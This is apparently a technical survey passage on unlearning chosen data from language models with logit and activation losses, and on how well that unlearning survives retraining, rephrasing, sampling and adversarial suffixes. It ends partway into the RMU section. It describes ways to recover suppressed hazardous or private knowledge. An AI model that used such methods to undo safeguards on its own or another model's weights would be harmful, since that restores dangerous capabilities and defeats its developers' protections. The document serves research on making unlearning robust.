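# Unlearning chosen data with activation and logit losses, and how well it survives retraining

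## What it means to unlearn through a loss function

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, this material may be a person's address, the text of a novel, or a body of knowledge such as virology laboratory techniques. Most methods train the model further. An engineer defines a number called the loss, and an optimiser changes the model's weights in many small steps to lower it. The loss in ordinary training is low when the model predicts text well, but in unlearning, part of the loss is low when the model handles the chosen text badly.

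Interest in unlearning began with privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to the question of how a company could honour one such request without discarding a model trained on thousands of other people's data. Copyright holders have a similar interest in unlearning, because models can reproduce their works. For AI safety, the most important motive is to remove hazardous knowledge, above all from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use, and that a user can switch off any filter outside the model. Any protection therefore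 has to be in the weights, although the user can train those too.

### From a token to a loss

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a stream of vectors that each layer adds to.

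Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow its last token, "is". The model looks up a vector for that token, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and this vector enters the residual stream. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" comes to carry something about "capital" and "France". After that the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on this one position alone:

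MLP(x) = W_out · g(W_in · x)

Here x is the vector in the stream, W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, and g is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Each output of g is a neuron. A common interpretation is that the MLP is a memory of keys and values. Each row of W_in is a key, a pattern to match against x. The better x matches the key, the more strongly the neuron fires and the more of its value, a fixed vector in W_out, it adds. For example, a neuron whose key matched "capital of France" could add a vector that favours "Paris". In practice, knowledge is usually spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, which is a large part of why nobody can simply cut it out.

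The vector for a token at a given layer is its activation, written h. After the last layer the model multiplies h by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The same multiplication works at earlier layers as well, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) explains, so a researcher can check which tokens a half-finished activation already favours. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

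pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "London", with logits 3.0, 1.6 and 1.3. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that comes next. If that token is "Paris", the loss is 0.36. If the logit of "Paris" is then lowered to −0.8 and the other two stay the same, its probability falls to 0.05 and the loss rises to 3.0.

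Raising a model's error on a text means raising its average loss over the text's tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4. A model can do much worse than this uniform guess, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the right token approaches zero. This lack of a limit causes problems for the simplest unlearning losses.

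### Two terms, and two places to attach them

Nearly every method in this family minimises a sum of this form:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ; forget set) + λ · L_retain(θ; retain set)

θ stands for the model's weights. The forget set is text on which error should rise, the retain set is text on which behaviour should stay the same, and the number λ sets how much the second aim counts against the first. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, use this objective, and *LEAF-OPD* (2026), from November 2026, still gives it as the general formulation. Since the optimiser lowers the whole sum, the forget loss has to fall as the model gets worse on the forget set. Cross-entropy with its sign reversed does that: the 0.36 and 3.0 above become −0.36 and −3.0.

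Without the retain loss, training could raise the model's error on virology by wrecking the entire model. If λ is too large, the weights hardly change. Even with a well-chosen λ, long training is unsafe. Pal and colleagues note that experimenters keep the number of passes over the data small, often just one, because a forget loss that rewards distance from the original model will eventually damage the model's other abilities.

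A loss term can act on the logits or on the activations at some layer, and Pal and colleagues tested one well-known method of each kind. Negative preference optimization (NPO) acts on the logits. Its forget loss pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, and its retain loss is usually plain cross-entropy. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations at an intermediate layer. Its forget loss pushes the activations of forget text towards random values, and its retain loss keeps the activations of retain text close to their original values.

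Where the loss attaches determines which weights can change, because gradients flow backwards from that point. A loss on the logits can alter every layer, whereas a loss on the activations at layer 7 can alter only layers 1 to 7. The later layers stay the same but receive a vector unlike any in their training. A logit loss constrains only the final scores, and many different internal changes can produce the same scores.

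### From sample texts to a region of activation space

An unlearning algorithm works from sample texts about the knowledge to be erased. The source corpora for hazardous biology and cybersecurity hold about 25,000 articles, of which the original RMU experiments used the first 600, according to Pal and colleagues. The aim is a model that fails on the whole subject, including questions that none of those articles covers, so the loss has to generalise from the sample to similar material.

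Related texts produce related activations. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) recorded a model's activations on exam questions from 14 high-school subjects at an early, a middle and a late layer, then projected them onto a plane. Each subject formed its own cluster at all three layers. However, such projections tend to make clusters look cleaner than they are. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) instead located density peaks in the activations themselves and found that the separation depended on the prompt. When the prompt included five worked examples, the peaks matched single subjects, but without examples there were fewer peaks and many mixed subjects.

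A data cluster is a body of related text, specified in practice by a sample corpus, whose activations lie close together. The manifold of the cluster is the low-dimensional region of activation space that they occupy. Each activation has thousands of coordinates, but far fewer numbers would be enough to locate it within this region. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this picture with estimates of how many dimensions activations actually occupy. Researchers also use "manifold" for much smaller things, such as the set of activations that encode a single concept. For example, *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes one model that represents the number of characters in a line along a curve, and another whose activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere that matches the night sky.

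Unlearning methods usually have to rely on a cruder description. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, define the "forget concept" as the subspace spanned by the activations of the forget examples, each averaged over its tokens and scaled to length one. A subspace is flat, so it can contain a curved manifold but not follow its shape. Taken literally, the definition also fails when there are more examples than coordinates, because noise alone would make them span the entire space. Methods that need such a subspace keep only its leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The forget subspace is also never cleanly separate from the rest. Virology, for example, shares much with the ordinary biology that a developer wants to keep. Tang and Khanna cite evidence that unlearning gets harder the more the activations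 of forget and retain text overlap.

By one measure, unlearning generalises from a sample to its cluster further than had been assumed. Pal and colleagues ran RMU on a random 5% of the biology forget set and, by training for more passes, got almost the same drop in accuracy as with the full set. With 1%, it took over 70 passes. Their explanation is that keywords extracted from the forget set account for much of the effect. If a small set of keywords drives the result, the training may have taught the model to go wrong when virology vocabulary appears, rather than removing its knowledge of virology.

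### Suppression and removal

A model can answer virology questions equally badly whether the knowledge has been removed from its weights or only suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but does not reach the output. The key-value picture of the MLP shows how suppression comes about. Suppose a few dozen neurons jointly add a vector favouring the right answer. Training could erase those values, or leave them in place and have a later layer add a small vector that cancels them. Both changes raise the loss equally, so nothing in the loss favours erasure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually learns only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities. A retrainer, someone who has the unlearned model's weights and trains it further to recover what it lost, would need to undo only the wrapper.

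Bogen and colleagues use the two words a little differently. They apply "removal" to particular training documents, and the "gold standard" is to train a new model from scratch without those documents. This is far too expensive to do on request. It also guarantees less than it appears to, because models generalise. A model that never saw a picture of Spiderman may still produce something very like him, and a model that never read a certain fact may infer it from related facts.

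In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) add a level between suppression and true forgetting, where training has weakened the internal representation without eliminating it. They then ask which adversary each level would stop. Suppression is enough against someone who tries to get a model to recite a copyrighted text by prompting. They hold that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, and they conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. Their standard is strict because it requires equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. A method can fall short of that standard and still make the knowledge harder to restore through retraining.

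No one can yet tell which facts a model contains by inspecting its weights, so the practical test is to retrain the model and see which facts return. In a careful version of this test, set out in the online essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, experimenters retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and ask it about others. The essay describes the techniques tested as much closer to teaching a model to refuse than to removing information.

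### Who retrains, with what, and for how long

What knowledge the model recovers depends on what data the retrainer has. If the retrainer has the forget data, they can train on the same text that was used for unlearning. The model will then almost certainly recover the knowledge, but the result is hard to interpret because the retraining data contains the answers.

A retrainer may have related facts from the same subject but not the unlearned facts themselves. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests this case. The experimenters made a model unlearn five topics, retrained it on two of them and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 retraining steps and 9 after 1,000.

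If retraining a model on unrelated data brings back knowledge it had unlearned, that knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the data contains none of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) reports this result for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia. Training it on "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin printers use as filler, brought back its old answers about as well as training it on passages about Harry Potter.

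The same researchers showed that retraining data can be related to the forget set through sentence structure as well as topic. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn ten of the authors, then tried to bring back those ten authors' full names. Retraining on other questions about the same people, such as where they were born, did little, while retraining on questions that asked for different authors' full names did much more. In one configuration, the full-name questions restored names within a few updates, when the questions about the same people had restored none. Shared sentence structure mattered more than shared subject, so an experimenter who checks only that the retraining data avoids the topic may misjudge how close it is to the forget set.

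Retraining budgets are measured in examples, steps or tokens. A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text, so the same number of steps can cover very different amounts of text. O'Brien and colleagues retrained for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, or about 30,000 tokens a step. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every unlearned model the same budget of 50 documents and at most 500 steps. Unequal budgets can produce spurious findings. An earlier benchmark reported that retraining recovers more when the data is closer to the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the more relevant datasets were also larger, and so produced more steps. When they gave all datasets the same number of steps and took the best result reached during retraining, most of the difference disappeared.

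Casper and colleagues write that, among methods applied after pretraining, the best resistance confirmed by outside testers is several hundred steps of retraining. Even thousands of steps, they add, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Training data may be scarcer than time or money, though they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

### The fair comparison

A rise in accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning, because enough text on virology can teach the subject to a model that never knew it. The usual measure is the relearning gap, which is accuracy on the forget questions after retraining minus accuracy before it. This gap includes both recovered knowledge and new learning. Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 27% to 55%, while the same retraining budget raises the accuracy of a model that never saw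 the material from 26% to 35%. Then 9 of the unlearned model's 28 points come from new learning, and only the other 19 are evidence against the unlearning.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have learned anything about TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on held-out questions. Because facts about one invented person give no clue to facts about another, they expected no carry-over, but accuracy on the held-out questions rose substantially. The questions had regularities that a model could pick up without already knowing any of the facts. In an unlearning experiment, the same rise would have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

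An unlearned model can also resist retraining better than a model that never saw the data. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators that had unlearned one class of handwritten digit. After brief retraining, they produced fewer images of the forgotten digit than a model trained from scratch without it. This result did not hold on other image sets.

A reader of the essay on removing information from weights objected that perfect removal of Harry Potter might leave a gap of exactly the right shape for a little retraining to fill, so fast relearning wouldn't show that the information had stayed. The author replied that such a gap gives little confidence, since someone misusing the model could exploit it just as easily. That reply seems right for a developer worried about misuse, because what matters is how much less training the model needs than one that never had the knowledge. Such comparison models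 are rare because someone has to pretrain them. O'Brien and colleagues did this at 6.9 billion parameters, filtering the relevant documents out of the training data.

### Reading WMDP and MMLU scores

Most of the experiments report two numbers. One is a score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests for the knowledge the model should have lost. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released it with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are proxies that cover knowledge preceding, close to or forming a component of the truly dangerous kind, so that publishing them would not itself do harm. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not prove a model dangerous, because using facts in sequence takes more than knowing them.

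Each question has four options, so the target is 25%, the score expected from guessing. A score well below 25% doesn't indicate better forgetting, because a model generally has to use some information about which answer is right to be wrong more often than chance. Small differences from 25% mean little, since pure guessing on the 1,273 biology questions scores between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 19 cases out of 20. Feng and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B, a model common in these experiments, scores 64.4% on the biology questions before any unlearning, about 39 points above the target.

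*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, so a model that knows no biology but tends to pick long answers could score far above chance. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 questions that a model could answer from the options alone and removed them, leaving a more robust set of 868. On the full set, a model that knows no biology could still score in the thirties.

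MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects from law to physics, measures how much other knowledge the model loses. It too has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, but here the score should stay the same after unlearning. Averaging over so many subjects can hide damage to one of them. If accuracy in virology fell from 60% to 30% and nothing else changed, the mean over subjects would drop by only about half a point. Multiple-choice answers also don't show whether a model can still write a coherent paragraph, so Li and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

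## Losses on logits: gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

The simplest way to raise a model's error on a text is to reverse the sign of the loss used to train the model on it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) did this to GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They wanted a way to honour a person's request for deletion with little computation, so they picked 200-token passages that were fairly easy to extract from such models and trained GPT-Neo to assign them lower probability. The method is called gradient ascent because it moves the weights up the gradient, or slope, of the loss, whereas ordinary training moves them down it.

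### Why a reversed loss never comes to rest

The trouble with gradient ascent is already visible at the logits. If y is the token that actually comes next, the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to any logit zᵢ is

∂ℓ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

where the target t is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for all others. In the earlier example, "Paris", "Lyon" and "London" had probabilities of 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13. With "Paris" as the right answer, the three derivatives are −0.30, 0.17 and 0.13. Ordinary training moves each logit against its derivative, so "Paris" goes up and the other two go down. As the probability of "Paris" approaches 1, all three derivatives shrink to zero and training comes to rest.

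Gradient ascent flips the signs, so when "Paris" has a probability of 0.70, it lowers that token's logit with a force of 0.30. The force grows as the probability falls, reaching 0.95 at a probability of 0.05 and almost 1 at one in ten thousand, and it stays near 1 after that. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on text the model already finds unlikely and least on text it predicts with near certainty. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, which the model completed with "Ron" or "Hermione" almost 100% of the time. Gradient ascent on "Ron" takes many steps to make that answer unlikely, and the model then answers "Hermione" instead, because most of the probability taken from one token goes to the next most likely one.

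Lowering a token's logit on the forget set also affects unrelated text. The logit is the dot product of the activation h and that token's row of unembedding weights, so a gradient step that lowers it subtracts a multiple of h from the row. This lowers the token's logit on any other text whose activation points partly in the same direction. Even when the forget set is a novel, most of its tokens are ordinary English. If a character says "My name is Harry", a reversed loss on the last word mainly trains the model not to predict a name after "my name is".

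Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse. They proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a constant speed, without limit. They then saw the same thing on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the forgotten authors with that of a model trained without them. A value near 1 means the test found no difference, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they made a model forget two authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then collapsed. For ten or twenty authors, forget quality never rose above 0.05. Stopping early does little to help, because the best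 step to stop at varied from case to case with no pattern they could see.

Jang and colleagues used a criterion separate from the loss, judging a passage forgotten once the model could predict and reproduce it no better than text it had never seen. Under their conditions, the larger models lost little or nothing on general benchmarks, and scores on one benchmark rose by 8 to 10 points in the best cases. But forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, which they could reduce by working through the passages in smaller batches. So gradient ascent can work for a few short strings, but a whole subject such as virology is a much larger target.

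### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set:

L = log p(forget text) − λ · log p(retain text)

On retain text that the model already predicts well, probability minus target is close to zero, so the retain term has almost no effect until the damage has begun. The gradient ascent term, however, gets stronger as the model's predictions on the forget data get worse. Raising λ delays the collapse but doesn't correct this imbalance. In a small synthetic task where Zhang and colleagues could measure the drift directly, the model trained with gradient ascent diverged from the correct predictions on the retain data, with or without the retain term.

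A common variant replaces cross-entropy on the retain set with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which penalizes any change in the model's predictions there. This protects all of the model's predictions, including its second and third choices, but its gradient is also zero at the start of training.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term itself so that it lets go. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, in which the better answer should become more likely and the worse one less likely than in the original model. Text to be forgotten has no better counterpart, so they kept only the half of the formula that deals with the worse answer. Let r be the current probability of the text divided by its probability under the original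 model. The loss is then

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

This can't fall below zero, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no floor. The number β sets how soon the loss flattens out. Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

∇L_NPO = w · ∇log p(text), with w = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and NPO matches gradient ascent. If β = 0.1 and training has made the text 20 nats less likely (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), r^β is e⁻², or 0.135, and w is 0.24. At 50 nats, r^β is e⁻⁵ and w is 0.013. Gradient ascent has a weight of 1 at both points. In the simple setting where Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves away at constant speed, the distance under NPO grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Taking ten times as many steps multiplies the distance under gradient ascent by ten, but adds only a roughly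 fixed amount to the distance under NPO.

On TOFU the difference was large. With ten authors to forget, only versions of NPO scored above 0.05 on forget quality, and with twenty, only NPO plus a retain term did so while keeping the model useful. By raising the weight of the retain term to 12, Zhang and colleagues could make a model forget 90% of the authors. They were surprised to find that a moderately heavier retain term also improved forget quality. This makes sense because the score compares the model with one never trained on the forgotten authors, which still answers in fluent sentences but gets the facts wrong, so a model that produces gibberish scores poorly. They suggest that the retain term preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts.

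NPO's weight slows the collapse, but the loss does not favour removing knowledge over suppressing it. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on a study in which published models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO seem to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it at the end.

### What SimNPO changes

NPO measures forgetting as the drop in a text's log-probability from the original model, and *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong measure. Suppose one text starts at a log-probability of −5 because the model has memorized it, and another starts at −60. After each has fallen by 50 nats, NPO's gradient is close to zero for both. The first text is now at −55, still more likely than the second was before unlearning.

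Length also matters, because r is the ratio for the whole text. A 50-token answer becomes 20 nats less likely when each token loses about a third of its probability, whereas in a 500-token document each token needs to lose only 4%. At the start the weight is 1 for every text, so long answers take up most of the early training because they have more tokens, though Fan and colleagues find them easier to forget. When they split the TOFU answers by length, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter.

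SimNPO drops the original model from the formula and uses the average token instead. Write p̄ for the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the text, and n for the number of tokens. With the method's optional margin left at zero,

L_SimNPO = (2/β) · log(1 + p̄^β), and w = (1/n) · 2p̄^β / (p̄^β + 1)

The weight now depends on how likely the text is, whatever its history. With β = 2, say, the second factor is 0.90 when the average token has a probability of 0.9 and 0.02 when it has a probability of 0.1. The first factor, 1/n, stops long texts from dominating. Fan and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, with ten authors to forget:

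| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap with the right answers about the other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Trained without the ten authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Model utility combines scores on real authors, general facts and the invented authors the model should still know. It fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 under NPO, but answers about those invented authors lost about half their overlap with the correct answers (last column). Of everything the model should keep, these authors are the most similar to the forgotten ones. A developer who removed virology while trying to keep the rest of biology would face a similar problem.

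Fan and colleagues also retrained both models for three passes over a fifth of the forgotten questions. Forget quality declined more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO, and the gap was clearest when the retraining used the shortest answers, which NPO had forgotten least well. SimNPO forgets more evenly than NPO, but these results are not yet evidence that it removes anything from the model.

### Giving the logits a target

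All these losses lower the probability of certain predictions without specifying what should replace them. The derivative "probability minus target" suggests another approach: keep ordinary cross-entropy and change the target. If t is a full set of probabilities that a model without the knowledge might produce, the derivative for each logit is pᵢ − tᵢ, which is zero when the two match, so the loss needs no separate mechanism to stop the updates. However, t is hard to find because nobody has a version of the model that was never trained on the text.

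Eldan and Russinovich built their targets for the Harry Potter books in two ways and combined them. First they trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-chat further on the books, which made it see Harry Potter everywhere. Wherever this "reinforced" copy gives a token a higher logit than the original does, the token probably has something to do with the books. They therefore lower it:

z_generic = z_original − α · ReLU(z_reinforced − z_original)

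ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only the logits that rose in the reinforced copy are lowered. The value of α was 5. Suppose the original model gives "magic" a logit of 4.0 and "art" 2.5 after "Harry Potter studies", and the reinforced copy gives them 4.6 and 2.1. The altered logit of "magic" is 4.0 − 5 × 0.6 = 1.0. "Art" keeps its 2.5 because its logit fell, and it becomes the new top choice.

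This subtraction fails when the original model already gives an answer such a high probability that more training hardly changes its logit. It can also backfire if the reinforced copy merely favors "Hermione" over "Ron" in some sentence, because the formula then lowers only the logit for "Hermione". So they had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with bland replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the translated text, used its logits there in place of z_original, and took the top token after the subtraction as the label for each position. They then fine-tuned the original model to predict these labels from the untranslated books.

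The method has no separate retain term. Much of the retention is built into the target, because where a sentence contains nothing peculiar to the books, the label is usually what the model would have predicted anyway. After 120 steps, the model's score for familiarity with the books had fallen from 0.290 to 0.007, while its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had fallen from 0.440 to 0.414. The reinforced copy alone barely reduced familiarity, and the dictionary alone matched the combined result only by lowering scores on general benchmarks more.

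The method uses a dictionary to replace invented names, which are common in a fantasy series but rare in a textbook, and Eldan and Russinovich doubt whether it would work on non-fiction. Even after unlearning, their model still named Hogwarts when they asked it for fictional schools. To and Le tested this method alongside gradient ascent and NPO in *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025). They found that models judged to have forgotten the books could still reveal details when the prompt ended with an automatically generated suffix.

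Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) does without both the dictionary and the second training run. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, start from the observation that a model predicts different words after a preamble that attributes the text to an expert than after one that attributes it to a novice. The ratio between the two shows which words carry expertise. The target is the model's normal prediction, shifted towards the novice:

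P_target(token) ∝ P(token) · [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

In logits, this is z + η(z_novice − z_expert), apart from a constant that softmax ignores. Suppose only a correct technical term and a vague word could come next, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the expert preamble makes them 0.8 and 0.2, the novice preamble makes them 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 1, the target gives the technical term a probability of about 0.09.

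The forget loss is the cross-entropy between the new model's predictions and this target on forget text. The retain loss is the cross-entropy between its predictions and the original model's on other text. For smaller models, a third term trains on passages generated from the target, so that the model stays fluent when asked about the erased subject. The method is a kind of distillation, in which one model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher here is the original model with its logits altered. Gandikota and colleagues train only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the existing weights, and place them in the early layers, where they found the change most precise.

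On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.7% and MMLU from 58.5% to 56.6%. On Llama-3-70B, it lowered the biology score from 82.4% to 32.1%. Both final biology scores are in the range that a model with no knowledge of biology could reach on the full question set. Gandikota and colleagues also claim that models treated with ELM respond more fluently to questions about the erased subject than models treated with competing methods. Their results support this for Zephyr-7B but not for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where text from the model treated with RMU, the activation method, had a perplexity of 3.0 under a second model, compared with 7.4 for ELM (lower is more fluent). RMU also erased much less from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leaving the biology score at 46.2% compared with 32.2% for ELM, so the RMU model may have been more fluent partly because it still knew more about the subject.

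A well-chosen target solves the problem of collapse, but not that of suppression.

### Asking again in other words

One easy check is to rephrase the questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues did this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft that Microsoft Research presented in a post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, a relative of NPO that also rewards plausible wrong answers. For the leakage test, the models had to forget two authors (40 questions). A second language model rephrased each question in eight styles, such as role-play, a hypothetical or a multiple-choice question, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it gave away, and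 any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Leak rate under changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Before unlearning, the rate was 87.5%, so by this measure the methods with near-perfect forgetting scores gave almost no protection. Multiple-choice questions produced leaks from models unlearned with the three logit methods only 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 82.5% to 90% for appeals to authority. Plain translation into seven other languages produced leaks in under 3% of cases, though by a different, stricter measure.

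The gap is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. A forget quality of 0.999 is a p-value, and with 40 questions the test can detect only large differences. The leak threshold of 0.2 is also easy to cross. One answer scored as a complete leak gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author with the surname Al-Kuwaiti, which a model that had never heard of him might well guess. A human who checked ten responses disagreed with the automatic judge on three, and in two of those the judge had mistaken a plausible but wrong answer for a leak. Without the rate for a model that never learned about these authors, we can't tell how much of the 73% to 84% is memory.

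A simpler test supports the same conclusion. *Leak@k* (2026) reports that almost all existing unlearning methods appear to work when the model always outputs its most likely token, as it usually does in benchmarks, but leak the unlearned data when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, as chatbots normally do. This is unsurprising for losses that act on logits. A model can pass the first test as long as the right answer is no longer the most likely one, but an answer with a probability of 5% will still turn up within a few dozen samples.

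### Retraining after gradient ascent and NPO

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well six unlearning methods withstand retraining: gradient ascent alone, with a cross-entropy retain term, and with a KL retain term; NPO alone and with a KL term; and training on random labels. They used all six to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, and three of them to unlearn mathematics from Qwen-2.5-7B.

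They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining brings performance back to about its original level, and irreversible if it doesn't. Separately, they call forgetting catastrophic if the whole model has collapsed. An ideal method would therefore cause irreversible but not catastrophic forgetting, with lasting damage confined to the forget set.

After a single unlearning request, retraining could reverse all six methods. At the highest learning rate tried in this setting (how far each step moves the weights), gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 60.3%, and retraining on that set brought it back to 76.9%. NPO lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 75.2%, and retraining brought it back to 77.0%. The relearning gap, which is the accuracy regained through retraining, was almost 17 points for gradient ascent and less than 2 for NPO. NPO's gap was small only because it had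 unlearned so little, and a small gap is evidence that unlearning survives retraining only if accuracy first dropped a lot.

The retain set gives better evidence than the forget set of what stayed in the weights, because the retraining data contained the forget-set answers. Gradient ascent had also lowered accuracy on retain text from 65.5% to 50.9%, and retraining on the forget set alone restored it to 65.5%. The retraining data contained no retain text, so most of that ability must have survived in the weights.

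Xu and colleagues then sent Yi-6B 100 unlearning requests in a row, at different learning rates. Each cell below gives accuracy after unlearning, then after retraining:

| Method and learning rate | Forget set (originally 78.9%) | Retain set (originally 65.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| NPO, 0.000003 | 78.3% → 81.2% | 64.1% → 65.4% |
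| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8% → 57.0% | 37.9% → 45.6% |
| Random labels, 0.000003 | 0.4% → 80.5% | 0.7% → 65.3% |
| Random labels, 0.00003 | 0.0% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |

At the lower rate, a model trained on random labels was almost entirely broken but still recovered completely. At ten times that rate, the damage lasted but also affected the rest of the model. None of the Yi-6B results shows performance staying low on the forget set while recovering on the retain set. Qwen behaved similarly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, of which it originally solved 80.1%. After six requests at the low rate, gradient ascent had reduced its score to zero, and retraining raised it to 83.2%. At ten times the rate, retraining raised the score only to 1.1%.

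Several of the retrained models exceeded their original accuracy on the forget set, so part of the relearning gap in these experiments is new learning. That can't explain why the same retraining failed at the higher rate, and Xu and colleagues looked for the reason in the activations. The leading principal components of each layer's activations had stayed close to those of the original model where forgetting was reversible, but had moved far from them where it was irreversible. Small changes to the weights near the output were enough to ruin the predictions while leaving the activations in earlier layers nearly unchanged.

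## A loss on activations: representation misdirection (RMU)

Xu and colleagues found in retraining experiments that forgetting was reversible when each layer's activations had stayed close to the original model's. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 with the WMDP benchmark, is designed to change a model's activations directly.

### The two terms

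Let h(t) be the activation that the model in training computes for token t at a chosen layer ℓ, and h₀(t) the activation that a frozen copy of the original model computes there. The loss is

L = mean over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

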